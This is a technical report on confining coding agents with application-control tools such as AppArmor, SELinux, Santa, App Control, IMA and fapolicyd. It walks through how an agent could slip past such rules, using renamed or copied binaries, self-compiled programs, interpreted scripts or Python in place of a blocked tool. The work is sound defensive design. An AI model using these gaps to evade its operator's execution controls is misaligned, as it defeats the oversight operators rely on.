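1. Many vital files have well-known names, and what matters is the content a program gets when it asks for that name. Restricting access by name protects this directly.
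2. A rule can cover a file that doesn't exist yet. A computer may have no /etc/hosts file, and the administrator may still want to control who can create one. With labels, the administrator has to create an empty file to hold the label or write a more complicated policy for the whole of /etc.
3. A profile can group files as its author likes, for example all the Perl scripts in a web directory, whatever rules or labels other policies use there. A label policy treats all files with the same label alike. To separate some of them, the administrator has to split the label, relabel the files and revise the policy.
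4. Administrators already think about a computer in terms of file names. With labels, they also have to look up which files should have which label.
5. Some file systems hold no labels. Cowan named version 3 of the network file system NFS and FAT32, the usual format for USB sticks. A path rule can still distinguish between the files there.

SELinux's rules for new files with particular names, described in the previous section, now cover part of the second case.

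Cowan traced much of the dispute to how names and labels relate to files. Deny rules fail in name-based systems because many names can lead to one file, while ad hoc groupings fail in label-based systems because one label can cover many files. He listed strengths of names but didn't claim they were better overall, saying that each strength had a counterpart in some situation where labels were superior.

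| | Rules by name | Rules by label |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Many names can lead to one file | One label can cover many files |
| What fails | A rule that denies one file | A rule for only some of the files that share a label |
| In the example | A rule against /usr/bin/fetch does not cover the file's other names | A rule about `bin_t` cannot separate fetch from git |

The problem with label rules is easier to notice than the problem with name rules. An administrator who tries to write a label rule for fetch alone runs into it immediately, and once they have split the label, the rule applies to fetch under every name. A deny rule by name is easy to write and appears to work until someone runs the program under another name.

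Cowan's scheme describes a single file with its names and its label. Labels handle links better than paths do, but that advantage doesn't automatically extend to copies, which are separate files and usually easier for an agent to make. The kernel developers spent most of their effort on links, mounts and renames.

### AppArmor's later deny rules

AppArmor now has deny rules, although Cowan had called a similar rule broken. According to AppArmor's documentation, they can remove permissions that an allow rule grants, and they override all other rules of the same priority. A developer explained on the project's mailing list, in *deny and selectively allow in AppArmor?*, that the order of the rules makes no difference. Smith writes in *Add "inline" deny and add rule (ideny , iadd)* that AppArmor adds up everything the profile allows and then subtracts everything it denies.

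Smith was asking for a way to make exceptions to a deny rule. AppArmor's developers have since added one. Each rule can have a numerical priority, and a rule with a higher number completely overrides lower ones where they overlap, as a change note in AppArmor's repository explains. The deny rule in that note still names a path, so the old weakness remains. How much it matters depends on what the rest of the profile allows:

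| The agent's profile | /usr/bin/fetch | A copy of fetch in the project directory |
|---|---|---|
| Allows a list of tools without fetch | AppArmor refuses | AppArmor refuses |
| Allows everything in /usr/bin, denies /usr/bin/fetch | AppArmor refuses | AppArmor refuses, because no rule allows that path |
| Allows programs from anywhere, denies /usr/bin/fetch | AppArmor refuses | The copy runs |

In the second profile, the deny rule usefully excludes one program among hundreds, an ad hoc distinction that takes a lot of work to make with labels. The rule works because the profile is still an allowlist and the agent can't write to /usr/bin. The last profile relies on the deny rule alone, so Cowan's objection applies in full.

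In 2007, Pavel Machek proposed a test that resembles the last profile. Anyone could have an administrator's shell on a computer where AppArmor permitted everything except reading one secret file. He admitted that AppArmor wasn't designed for this, and Lang asked why it should then be the test. An operator who gives an agent a general-purpose shell and forbids one program is using AppArmor for much the same task.

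AppArmor also has an alias rule for known second names. According to the project's *apparmor 2.3 -> 2.8 change summary*, an administrator can declare that /home/ also appears as /data/home/, and rules for the first location then cover the second. This only helps with names that the administrator can list in advance, not with one that somebody invents later.

### A comparison of shipped policies in 2009

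Participants in the kernel debate had argued about mechanisms and measured very little. Chen, Li and Mao (2009), in *Analyzing and Comparing the Protection Quality of Security Enhanced Operating Systems*, examined the policies that Linux distributions shipped. They reasoned that these policies determine how much protection users get, because very few people change them.

One tool collects facts about a running computer: its files, users, services, ordinary permissions, and SELinux or AppArmor policy. It treats every program within an attacker's reach as one the attacker might take over, then works out what rights the attacker would gain and which further programs would come within reach. From the resulting graph of possible attacks, it extracts the minimal paths. Each path is a set of programs that the attacker must compromise to reach a goal, with no unnecessary ones. A system with fewer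 paths, or with paths that require more programs, offers better protection.

In the main scenario, an attacker on the network wants to load malicious code into the kernel:

| System | Paths through one program | Paths through two programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 8.04 with AppArmor | 3 | 34 |
| Ubuntu 8.04 with SELinux | 6 | 97 |
| Fedora 8 with SELinux | 1 | 13 |

On Ubuntu, AppArmor did clearly better. Every attack path under AppArmor also existed under SELinux, which had additional ones. Ubuntu's SELinux policy meaningfully confined only one of the seven services that accepted network connections and ran with administrator rights. For an attacker who already had an account on the computer, the difference was small, with 19 paths under AppArmor and 21 under SELinux.

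Fedora used SELinux, as the second Ubuntu system did, but had far fewer attack paths, so the policy evidently mattered more than the choice between path-based and label-based control. Ubuntu's default module today is AppArmor, and if its developers already favoured it then, their SELinux policy may have received less attention. Chen and colleagues also counted every program as equally hard to compromise, an assumption they acknowledged is questionable. Cowan was the paper's shepherd, a reviewer who helps authors revise a paper before publication.

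In another scenario relevant to Safford's objection, an attacker leaves a malicious program on the computer and waits for a user to start it by accident. Neither system offered strong protection, because both confined only certain known programs and neither could distinguish a program the attacker had left from one that belonged there. Labels could in principle have made that distinction, but the shipped SELinux policies didn't use them for it.

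These numbers describe software from 2007 and 2008 and can't be applied to current distributions. The method is still instructive, particularly because it included ordinary file permissions. Leaving those out of the analysis for Ubuntu with SELinux added five one-program paths that an attacker couldn't have used.

### How the matter stands

At the 2006 summit, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, sided with those who thought that paths were no reason to block AppArmor. By April 2008 he had ruled that path-based modules were acceptable, according to Corbet (2008), in *TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security*. His ruling did not settle the theoretical dispute. Schaufler's module, Smack, had also become the first after SELinux to enter the kernel, which ended talk of removing the module interface. AppArmor's code for reconstructing paths still delayed its acceptance. The kernel's developers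 merged AppArmor in 2010, in version 2.6.36.

Distributions have gone both ways since. The AppArmor project lists their defaults and recommends using whichever module a distribution has chosen, because it is better tested there:

| Distribution | AppArmor | SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, Debian | Default | Supported |
| Linux Mint | Default | Unsupported |
| openSUSE | Supported, default until February 2025 | Default since February 2025 |
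| Red Hat Enterprise Linux, CentOS, Fedora | Unsupported | Default |
| Arch Linux | Supported | Unsupported |

The openSUSE change in the table applied only to new installations of Tumbleweed, the edition that receives continuous updates (DeMaio, 2025, *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default*). Existing systems kept AppArmor, new users could still select it, and the Leap 15 edition didn't change.

The dispute over paths and labels played little part in the decision. In the discussion following Hu's *Announcement* (2025), the contributor Neal Gompa gave three reasons for SELinux: a larger community, wider acceptance where security requirements are high, and better continuing development. Some users complained that SELinux was too complicated, and one found that it suddenly blocked all his games. Another wrote that he could switch off one troublesome profile in AppArmor, while SELinux was in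 practice all or nothing, and that openSUSE didn't install the tools for inspecting the policy by default. SELinux can, however, make a single domain permissive. In *Ubuntu next?* (2025), Schaufler regretted the move, saying that SELinux's very fine controls are a poor match for many problems.

In 2007, Morris pointed out that AppArmor controlled files and certain administrative privileges but not shared memory, network connections or other channels between programs. This criticism was unrelated to names, and Wagner, who found the complaints about paths weak, considered it serious. Cowan called the omission a compromise for the sake of simplicity and said his team was working on it.

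AppArmor's coverage has grown since, but SELinux's is still wider. The AppArmor project's own comparison counts the hooks each module uses, which are the points where the kernel calls the module for a decision. In Linux 6.19, SELinux uses 217 and AppArmor uses 80. The project accepts that SELinux's coverage is more complete and says it is working to reduce the gap. It cautions that the count needs interpretation, because AppArmor can be more precise in some situations and because a module protects little where the policy leaves users unconfined, as Red Hat's does by default. The project has an interest in making this caveat, but it is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found. Both modules have a hook for the execution check, so the difference doesn't affect whether either can refuse to start fetch.

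Defaults can matter more than either count, especially for operators who run agents in containers. According to the AppArmor project, Docker, a widely used container system, gives each container an AppArmor profile on Ubuntu and Debian unless someone overrides it. On Red Hat's systems, Docker can use SELinux similarly, but only if the administrator enables it.

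## Identity by origin: signatures, installers and build tools

An operator can also recognise a program by its origin, which may be the company that signed it, the installer that delivered it or the tool that built it. The origin usually stays the same when a program is updated, whereas the hash changes. An origin also covers far more programs than a hash, because one company or compiler can produce thousands of them. The method is best developed on macOS and Windows, where publishers commonly sign individual program files.

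### How a signature binds a name to a file

To sign a program, a publisher hashes it and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check succeeds only if the program's hash is unchanged and the signature was made with that private key.

A key doesn't identify anyone, so the publisher also needs a certificate, a document that links the key to a name. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for such links, signs the certificate. Another authority may have signed the first authority's certificate, forming a chain. In the chain for Santa's own program file, the leaf certificate, at the bottom, names North Pole Security, Inc., and was issued by Apple's certification authority for developers. Apple's root certificate is at the top.

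The system still computes a hash over the same parts of the file as before (the Authenticode hash on Windows and the code directory on macOS). But the operator's rule now contains the publisher's identity instead of the hash, and the publisher supplies a new signed hash with each version.

### Santa's rules for signed programs

A developer who signs a Mac program gives it a signing ID, such as com.google.Chrome. Since any developer could choose the same text, Santa's Signing ID rules prefix it with a Team ID, a ten-character code that Apple issues to each developer organisation. Programs that Apple ships with macOS have no Team ID, so the rules use "platform" instead, as in platform:com.apple.curl.

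A Certificate rule covers everything a developer signs with one certificate. A Team ID rule covers everything from the developer's organisation, which may use several certificates and replace them over time. Santa checks for a Signing ID rule first, then a Certificate rule, then a Team ID rule, and uses the first one it finds.

Suppose fetch runs on a Mac and comes from the company that makes the operator's text editor. The operator can allow the company's Team ID and block fetch by its Signing ID. The editor and its updates run without further work, and fetch stays blocked after someone renames it, copies it to the project directory or installs a new version. A path-based deny rule wouldn't block the renamed file or the copy, a hash rule wouldn't block the new version, and a copy normally doesn't keep the original's SELinux label.

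Changing even one byte of the signed content invalidates the signature, so it no longer shows where the file came from. An optional Santa setting blocks programs with a bad signature. If no rule or path setting covers a program, Santa's Lockdown mode blocks it, Monitor mode lets it run, and Standalone mode holds it until the user approves.

Santa doesn't check whether a certificate has expired or been revoked. If someone steals a publisher's key and the issuer revokes the certificate, an existing allow rule keeps matching until the operator removes it.

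North Pole Security's *Every binary, decided before it runs* recommends signing identities for most policies, and hashes for approving a single build or blocking a known bad file. The design company Figma took roughly this approach, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. It first ran Santa in Monitor mode to learn which programs its employees used, then wrote Signing ID and Team ID rules for common applications such as Slack and Chrome. It also built a system that automatically generates hash rules for software packages.

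### App Control's publisher levels

App Control offers a similar range on Windows. Microsoft calls the choices rule levels:

| Level | What App Control compares | What an allow rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| FilePublisher | Issuing certificate, company name, file name stored in the program, version | One program, from a given version on |
| SignedVersion | Issuing certificate, company name, version | Everything from the company, from a given version on |
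| Publisher | Issuing certificate and company name | Everything from the company |
| LeafCertificate | The company's signing certificate | Everything signed with that certificate |
| PcaCertificate | Issuing certificate only | Everything from every company whose certificate leads to it |

Smart App Control, a related Windows feature, is broader still. Microsoft says it accepts signed code if the certificate comes from any authority in Microsoft's Trusted Root Program. A signature then shows only that a recognised authority issued the publisher a certificate. In its guidance on Australian security controls, Microsoft recommends a defined list of FilePublisher rules or file hashes, which are among the narrowest options.

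The broader levels need less maintenance, but they still need some. Leaf certificates expire relatively soon, and the administrator then has to update any rule that names one. Issuing certificates last longer, but they also change. Microsoft's *Windows support for the Application Control for Business new CA handling logic* (2025) describes new handling for rules that name Microsoft's own intermediate certificates, in connection with changes to its 15-year issuing certificates from July 2025.

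An App Control allow rule that gives only a minimum version allows that version and later ones. A deny rule that gives only a minimum version blocks that version and *earlier* ones, which an operator may not expect. For example, a FilePublisher rule that denies fetch with a minimum version of 2.0 doesn't match version 2.1, so the rule stops blocking fetch after an ordinary update to 2.1.

A valid signature also doesn't mean that a program is safe for an agent to run. Microsoft advises organisations to block some legitimate programs unless they need them, including its own build tool msbuild, which a coding agent on Windows may well need.

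### Names stored inside the file

App Control's FileName rules rely on a name in the program's resource header, normally the OriginalFileName attribute. Anyone who can edit the file can change that name. The FilePublisher level uses the same attribute but also requires the publisher's signature, which covers the header, so editing the name breaks the signature.

The administrator can choose another attribute from the header, such as ProductName. If a developer gives every program in an application the same ProductName, one rule can cover them all.

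A publisher's name has the same weakness if the software reads it without checking the signature. Broadcom's support article *App Control* explains that in Carbon Black App Control, which is a different product from Microsoft's, a custom rule with the criterion "File Publisher" doesn't block a file with a tampered certificate, because the criterion compares the text of the publisher's name without verifying the certificate. Broadcom says this is by design and points to a separate "Trusted Publisher" setting that does validate certificates. Operators therefore need to know how a product checks a publisher's name before they rely on that name.

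The rules respond to changes as follows:

| Rule | Someone renames the file | The publisher releases an update | Someone alters a byte of signed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Signing ID | Still matches | Still matches if the signing ID stays the same | The signature fails |
| Santa Certificate | Still matches | Matches until the publisher changes certificates | The signature fails |
| Santa Team ID | Still matches | Still matches | The signature fails |
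| App Control Publisher | Still matches | Matches while the company name and issuing certificate stay the same | The signature fails |
| App Control FilePublisher (allow) | Still matches | Matches if the stored name also stays the same and the version isn't too low | The signature fails |
| App Control FileName | Still matches | Usually still matches | Matches unless the change affects the stored name |

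When an altered program fails its signature check, it loses its approval under an allowlist, as it should, but it may also no longer match the denylist rule meant to block it, just as a padded file no longer matches a hash rule.

### Marks left by installers

Many programs have no signature, and administrators often know more about how a program reached the computer than about who wrote it. App Control's managed installer option can use this knowledge.

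The administrator names a trusted distribution tool, such as Microsoft Intune, in a special set of AppLocker rules. Microsoft's *Automatically allow apps deployed by a managed installer* explains that when the tool runs, Windows monitors it and every process it starts, and tags the files they write. App Control then lets a tagged file run unless a deny rule matches it. Microsoft's *Managed installer and ISG technical reference and troubleshooting guide* describes the tag as an extended attribute that administrators can read with a standard utility.

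The reputation option relies on Microsoft's judgement instead of the administrator's. When no rule covers a program and no managed installer delivered it, App Control sends the file's hash and signing information to a cloud service called the Intelligent Security Graph. The service uses machine learning to classify the file as known good, known bad or unknown, and App Control lets it run only if it is known good. Microsoft says that App Control records the approval in an extended attribute and periodically rechecks the file, since the service processes new data every 24 hours and the classification can change.

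Microsoft gives the order in which App Control considers all this:

1. It blocks a file that matches a deny rule.
2. It runs a file that matches an allow rule.
3. It runs a file that has an installer or reputation mark, if the policy accepts that kind of mark.
4. It asks the cloud service about any other file, if the policy allows this, and marks the file if the answer is good.
5. It blocks everything else.

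Such a mark, like an SELinux label, is stored outside the file's content and usually depends on which process wrote the file. However, it records only that the file is trusted, while an SELinux policy can give each type different rights.

Microsoft says that neither option gives the same security guarantees as explicit rules, partly because trust can spread too far. Some installers start the new program as soon as they finish. The marking then continues through the program's first run, and every file it writes during that run may also become trusted. A program that updates itself without the managed installer has the opposite problem, because its new files have no installer mark and App Control may block them.

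An operator could use Intune to install git, Python and the test tools on an agent's computer, leave out fetch, and have App Control allow files marked as installed by Intune. This works as long as the agent can't direct the installer. Microsoft warns that if a managed installer runs with a standard user's rights, that user, or malware running as that user, may be able to get around the policy. For the same reason, the operator shouldn't designate a package tool that the agent runs under its own account as a managed installer.

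### Programs that did not exist before

When a coding agent builds new programs, their hashes are not on any list, no publisher has released them, and reputation services have no record of them. Microsoft cites installers and applications that create program files while running as a typical case where the reputation option blocks legitimate software.

Signatures help little in identifying a developer's test builds. A developer can sign them with a development certificate, but North Pole Security's *The Complete Guide to CEL in Santa Rules* warns that Signing ID and Team ID rules never match code signed this way. In Santa's Standalone mode, the user can approve each new program with a fingerprint. Santa then creates a local rule, but for an unsigned program the rule has to use the SHA-256 hash, so the next build needs another approval.

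Santa's compiler rules avoid the prompts by extending trust from a build tool to what it writes. North Pole Security calls this transitive allowlisting. It works as follows:

1. The operator turns on transitive allowlisting and gives a build tool a rule with the policy "Allowlist Compiler".
2. The agent runs the build, and Santa allows the tool to start.
3. When the tool closes or renames a file it has written, Santa reads the file and checks whether it is a Mach-O binary, the format of compiled programs on macOS.
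4. If it is, Santa creates a rule that allows this program, on this computer only, for six months.
5. When the agent starts the program, Santa finds the new rule and lets it run.

If the agent changes a line and compiles again, Santa repeats the last three steps, and the operator never has to see a hash. But if the operator hasn't turned on transitive allowlisting, Santa treats the compiler rule as an ordinary allow rule, and the new programs get no rules of their own.

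A build usually involves several programs, and North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* explains that the rule has to name the last one that writes to the finished file. For Apple's Xcode, depending on the project, this may be the linker, which joins the compiled parts into one program; lipo, which combines versions for different processors; or codesign, which adds the signature.

Codesign is the risky choice for a compiler rule because it works on programs that already exist. North Pole Security warns that such a rule could allow any program to be re-signed and run. A program trusted under the rule may therefore not have been built on this computer.

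Santa can narrow such a rule by evaluating a short expression, written in Google's Common Expression Language (CEL), when the tool starts. An expression can grant compiler trust only if Xcode or another development environment is among the tool's ancestors, the chain of processes that launched it. North Pole Security says this makes codesign safe to designate as a compiler. Ancestor checks require Workshop, the company's commercial management product. Other expressions check that the compiler is producing output, or that it is working in a known build directory.

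Windows has a rough counterpart for applications that generate programs and immediately try to run them. Microsoft says it may sometimes be possible to designate such an application as a managed installer, after a proper review of its functionality and security.

### What a compiler rule proves when the agent writes the source

North Pole Security says that compiler rules exist to let developers work in Lockdown mode. This makes sense for a trusted developer, who knows what the source code is for and takes responsibility for the result. The main danger is a finished program from outside, such as malware in an email attachment, which no local build tool wrote.

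When the agent writes the source, the rule still establishes that an approved tool wrote the program on this computer within the past six months. A program that the agent downloads ready-made gets no rule from the compiler. A plain copy of fetch gets no rule either, because the program that makes the copy isn't a build tool. This helps protect an operator who mainly worries about malicious downloads.

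The rule is not evidence of what the program does. A compiler translates whatever source it receives, and here the source comes from the agent, which the operator wants to restrict. If the agent writes a program that downloads files, Santa allows it for the same reason it allows a program that sorts a list. This can happen without bad intent, since many ordinary projects include code that fetches data. The agent may also build source code that it obtained elsewhere and never examined, and the resulting program gets the same six-month rule.

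That rule also stays in force after the agent's task ends. A developer who uses the same Mac could start the program months later, and Santa would allow it without checking who wrote it.

Santa approves whatever the agent compiles when the operator trusts the compiler in builds that the agent starts. Narrowing the compiler rule to exclude those builds doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then can't test its compiled programs in Lockdown mode. Stricter checks on the compiler, such as requiring a recent version, make the compiler more trustworthy but don't check the source code.

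A better approach is to let new programs run with fewer rights, as the SELinux policy with a separate test domain does. *Announcing Santa 2026.5* (White, 2026) introduced a similar feature in Santa, a rule type still in beta that confines a program to a sandbox profile with only the rights it needs. Under a profile that forbids network access, a program may be able to run its tests but not download anything, regardless of who wrote its source.

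Compiler rules matter only for compiled programs. According to North Pole Security's *Known limitations*, Santa deliberately ignores scripts, so a Python script the agent writes needs no approval of its own.

### Labels on the agent's process

Most of the rules so far in this section apply equally to everyone who starts a given file. That is often too crude on a developer's laptop, where the developer may need fetch every day but the agent, which runs under the same account, shouldn't use it at all. The rule then has to depend on whether the developer or the agent is starting the file.

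Santa first let rules identify an agent among a program's ancestors, the chain of processes that led to its launch. North Pole Security's *Announcing Workshop 2026.2* lists restricting AI agents' access to tools such as curl among the main uses of this feature. The company's example for the matching Santa release allows Apple's curl except when Claude starts it. The rule recognises curl by its own signature and the agent by the signature of a process further up the chain, so it also applies if the agent starts curl through a shell or a test script.

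The chain of ancestor processes can be incomplete because macOS detaches background services from the session that launched them. Such a service may have only launchd, the system's first process, as its ancestor. North Pole Security therefore considers ancestor rules a good signal for foreground programs but not a complete guard for background services.

In version 2026.9, Santa added annotations, which are names that a rule attaches to a running process. When Claude Code starts, a rule can give its process the annotation "claude-code". By default, every process that it starts or duplicates receives the same annotation, and so do the processes that those start. The operator can limit how far it spreads. A rule for fetch then only has to check whether the process that is about to run it has the annotation:

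| Who starts fetch | Annotation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, from a terminal | None | It runs |
| The agent, through its shell | claude-code | Santa blocks it |
| A test script that the agent started | claude-code | Santa blocks it |

An annotation can also include a number that identifies a single run, as in claude-code-4521-18734. This distinguishes programs started in different sessions, which helps someone later work out what a particular run did.

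Annotations also work with fallback rules, which Santa checks only when no specific rule matches, so an operator can treat unknown programs differently inside and outside an agent's run. North Pole Security's *Announcing Santa 2026.4* describes annotations as a way to make Lockdown "livable for developers".

The annotation resembles an SELinux domain, since both belong to a process and can pass to the programs it starts. But Santa must still recognise the agent's harness by its file before attaching the annotation. If the operator identifies the harness by a hash, an update changes the hash and later runs start without an annotation. A rule that blocks fetch only for annotated processes would then let the agent use fetch. Identifying the harness by a Signing ID is safer, provided it has its own.

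Annotations also pass only to a process's descendants, so they may not reach services that macOS starts separately. Annotations require Workshop, and Santa can't cache the decisions, so it has to evaluate the rule every time the program starts. This can slow down a computer if the program runs thousands of times a day.

Windows can label processes too, with AppId tags. App Control adds a tag to the process of any program that passes a tagging policy, and other software can check for the tag. Microsoft's example is a firewall rule that lets only processes with a certain tag connect. An operator could tag the harness, which has to reach the language model, and have the firewall refuse connections from untagged programs. The agent could still start fetch, a padded copy of fetch or a program it had just compiled, but none of them could download anything through the firewall unless the tagging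 policy also covered them.

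## Code that runs without a program being started

When a coding agent runs a project's tests, it may start only one program, the Python interpreter. Python then reads the test files and runs the code in them. It may also load compiled libraries into its own process, and some language runtimes generate new machine code in memory as they run. None of this needs another call to execve, so a rule that applies only when a program starts has no effect on it.

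### Libraries

A shared library is a file of compiled code that many programs can use. A process loads one through a kernel call that maps the file, making its content available in the process's memory. The call specifies whether the content should be executable, so the kernel can identify the library by its file and apply a rule for code.

IMA treats starting a program and mapping a file as separate events. According to *Policy Syntax* in the IMA documentation, a BPRM_CHECK rule applies when a process is about to execute a file, and an MMAP_CHECK rule applies when a process maps a file such as a library. A policy with only BPRM_CHECK rules does not cover libraries. MMAP_CHECK also covers a file that a process opened for reading and later mapped as code.

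The default policy in the Linux kernel documentation measures files at both points, but measuring never blocks anything. Appraisal can block a file, but by default it doesn't check a library that the agent compiled under an ordinary account, because root doesn't own the library file.

SELinux requires the `execute` permission for the library's type, and the same permission governs starting programs. AppArmor has a separate permission, `m`, for mapping a file at a given path as code. In the example SELinux policy, `agent_t` needs `execute` for `build_t` so that the agent can start its test programs in `test_t`. This also lets processes in `agent_t` load libraries from the build directory, and code in those libraries has the network access of `agent_t`. To prevent this, the operator also has to run the agent's shell and tools in a domain without network access.

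Under the rule reproduced in Debian's *41-shared-obj.rules*, the fapolicyd service lets any program open a library that is in the trust database and blocks all other libraries. This rule comes before the rules for programs because a typical program uses a dozen or more libraries. Some environment settings make a program load an additional library. If that library isn't in the trust database, fapolicyd blocks it but still lets the program run, according to Debian's *fapolicyd.rules*. An administrator can add a rule that stops the program too.

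Many Python packages contain compiled libraries, and fapolicyd doesn't automatically trust files that pip installs. A package that a coding agent installs successfully may therefore fail when a test tries to use it.

On Windows, App Control applies its policy to libraries as well as programs. AppLocker has separate rules for libraries, which are off unless an administrator enables them.

### Code generated in memory

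Java and most JavaScript engines use just-in-time compilers, which translate parts of a program into machine code while it runs. The new code has no path, file hash or file label because it was never in a file.

IPE therefore can't verify the integrity of such code, according to the Linux kernel documentation. It can still decide whether to allow a process's request for executable memory, so a policy that refuses by default can block the request. In one sample log entry in the documentation, IPE refuses a test program's request, and question marks appear where the path, device and inode would normally be.

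SELinux has permissions for this too. A process needs `execmem` to execute memory that doesn't come from a file, and `execmod` to execute part of a mapped file after changing it in memory. An operator can withhold `execmem` from the domain git runs in and grant it to the one a JavaScript engine runs in. Once a domain has the permission, SELinux doesn't check the code its processes generate. Withholding `execmem` from every domain would stop many common language runtimes from working properly.

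### Scripts

A script is harder to check than a library because an interpreter reads it like any other text file. Python makes the same request to the kernel whether it is about to run the file or count its words. The execution check covers a script that the agent starts directly, but if the agent starts the interpreter and gives it the script's name, the check covers only the interpreter. *Closing the script execution control gap* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024) attributes this difference to interpreters that are unaware of the system's security policy.

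IMA can check files when a process opens them for reading, but such a rule can't distinguish scripts from data. A rule covering everything the agent's account reads would also cover the source code the agent is supposed to edit.

The fapolicyd service uses the file's type instead. According to a copy of the project's introduction in Ecosyste.ms' *File Access Policy Daemon*, the default rules require every library, interpreted program and module to be trusted. The suggested test is to run a Python file from a home directory, which the default rules deny. A stricter set of rules also blocks languages other than Python and shell until the administrator enables them.

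For shell scripts, the developers aim only to ensure that every program a script calls meets the policy, because they see little difference between running a script and typing its commands by hand. An agent that sends commands to a shell is in much the same position as a person typing them.

A coding agent could hardly work under the default rule for Python, because its new test files aren't in the trust database. The project shows how to let a chosen group of users run scripts from their home directories, and an operator could make the same exception for the agent's account. Oracle's *About Policy Rules* puts rules for specific users and groups before the general language rules, which matters because fapolicyd applies the first rule that matches. The exception would allow every script the agent writes in its home directory, whatever the script does.

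Administrators can also exclude busy file systems from monitoring to save time. The service accepts this only if the file system is mounted with noexec, a setting that stops programs there from starting. However, noexec doesn't stop an interpreter elsewhere from reading a script on that file system and running it. The developers warn about this and provide a tool that administrators can use to look for such scripts before making the change.

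A trusted script can change after the check. Some interpreters read a script bit by bit as they run it, and Debian warns that anyone with write permission can add to the file while it runs. The agent should therefore have no write access to scripts that the policy trusts.

Windows relies on script interpreters to check whether App Control's policy allows a script, so App Control makes no decision about scripts run by an interpreter that doesn't check. When script enforcement is on, PowerShell makes this check and runs any script the policy doesn't allow in a restricted mode that blocks many of the language's more powerful features. App Control doesn't control the contents of batch files for the older Windows command processor, but it does check the programs they start.

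### How a Linux interpreter asks the kernel

Linux now has a similar arrangement. Its central part is AT_EXECVE_CHECK, an option for execveat, a variant of execve. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) describes how an interpreter should use it:

1. The interpreter opens the script and receives a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file.
2. It calls execveat with this number and AT_EXECVE_CHECK.
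3. The kernel checks whether the process would be allowed to execute the file, but doesn't start anything.
4. The kernel returns zero if the answer is yes and an error if it is no.
5. The interpreter runs or refuses the script, depending on the answer and on two flags attached to its process.

The kernel's response depends on the security modules as well as the ordinary file permissions. A rule can therefore identify a script by any attribute the active module uses, such as the script's path, label or signature. The kernel ignores the file's format, so the script doesn't need a first line that names an interpreter.

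The documentation recommends passing the descriptor because somebody could replace the file at the script's path between the check and the read. A descriptor keeps referring to the same file, but that file's content can still change. Salaün, who wrote the original interface, proposed an addition to address this problem in August 2025 in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*.

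With the SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE flag set, the interpreter should run only files that pass the check. With SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE set, it should refuse commands that a user types or passes as an argument. If commands arrive through an open file instead, the interpreter should run them only if that file passes the check.

| Restrict files | Deny interactive commands | What the interpreter should do | Where this is suitable |
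|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything, but still make the check so that administrators can log it | Systems preparing for stricter rules |
| On | Off | Refuse scripts that fail the check and accept typed commands | Partly restricted user sessions |
| Off | On | Run all scripts and refuse typed commands | Services whose scripts another system, such as IMA, already verifies |
| On | On | Refuse both typed commands and scripts that fail the check | Services that run only trusted scripts |

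A session manager, container system or sandbox can set the flags before it starts the interpreter. Each flag has a companion that locks it, and the documentation recommends setting this lock everywhere except in test environments. The interpreter shouldn't let a user's settings turn off the checks.

Denying interactive commands is impractical for a coding agent because the harness normally gives each command line to a shell as an argument, and a shell that followed the flag would refuse them all. If the operator restricted only files, the agent could still pass instructions to the shell or to Python without putting them in a file.

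Restricting files also achieves little if the agent can create files that pass the check. The documentation therefore calls for a consistent policy against arbitrary code, such as the W^X principle behind Android's ban on running programs from apps' data directories. On a coding agent's computer, that principle would block everything the agent writes, including new test scripts.

### Which interpreters ask

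Linus Torvalds merged the interface on 23 January 2025 for Linux 6.14, according to *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference talk list several earlier designs, including a separate system call, and software that would have to change, including Python, Perl, Bash and the C library.

The kernel can't force an interpreter to make the call, so a version of Python without it runs a script even if both flags are on. An interpreter that supports the interface should check every file it would interpret as code, so Python would have to check imported modules as well as the main script. Not every interpreter needs these checks. The Linux kernel documentation contrasts Python on a server, which can use any system call and file available to its user, with a web browser's JavaScript engine, which should already be sandboxed.

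Security modules have needed work too. Huang (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/2] ipe*, explained in November 2025 that the IPE module could evaluate an interpreter but not the scripts it ran. Huang's patches connected IPE to the new check. According to the Linux kernel documentation for version 6.19, which describes the result, existing interpreters do not get support automatically.

Few interpreters seem to have adopted the interface by late 2026, though nobody appears to have published a count. In the Python developers' forum discussion *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) and Linux executability*, the person proposing support for Python had found only an open issue for Perl and no progress on Bash or other interpreters. A Python developer replied that adding the checks to the standard version was probably not an option, partly because users would expect complete protection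 and the project lacked the staff to promise it. The developer suggested that organisations instead build their own version of Python with checking functions attached to its audit hooks, which report certain actions inside the interpreter.

Weston and Huruli (2025), in *Azure Linux with OS Guard*, wrote that Microsoft was contributing kernel changes to support interpreters such as Bash and Python. Even with those changes, the interpreters still have to make the execveat system call. Library support for the call was also incomplete in mid-2026, when Soss (2026), in *[PATCH v2] add execveat syscall wrapper*, proposed adding a function for it to musl, a small C library. The more common glibc has had one since 2021. The missing function is more an inconvenience than an obstacle, because an interpreter can make the system call without it.

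An operator who wants to use the flags should test the exact interpreters installed on the agent's computer, because a recent kernel and the right flags don't prove that any script gets checked.

### When the approved program can do the forbidden thing

The checks on Linux cover different kinds of code and use different attributes:

| Check | Library | Script given to an interpreter | Code generated in memory |
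|---|---|---|---|
| IMA | Hash or signature | Hash or signature, if the interpreter asks or the policy covers reading | No check |
| IPE | Verified volume or fs-verity digest | The same, if the interpreter asks | Can refuse the memory but can't verify the code |
| SELinux | Type | Type, if the interpreter asks | Can refuse the memory to a domain |
| AppArmor | Path | Path, if the interpreter asks | No check |
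| fapolicyd | Trust, path or hash | The same, for the file types in its rules | No check |

More checks can narrow these gaps in coverage. An administrator can add MMAP_CHECK to an IMA policy, and Python's developers could add the call to execveat. In each case, somebody can put a check at the moment when a process loads the code.

Even if every check works, an agent can use an allowed program to do what a blocked one does. Suppose the operator blocks fetch but allows Python because the agent needs it for the tests. Python's standard library can download files, so the agent can write and run a script that downloads the file the operator didn't want fetch to download.

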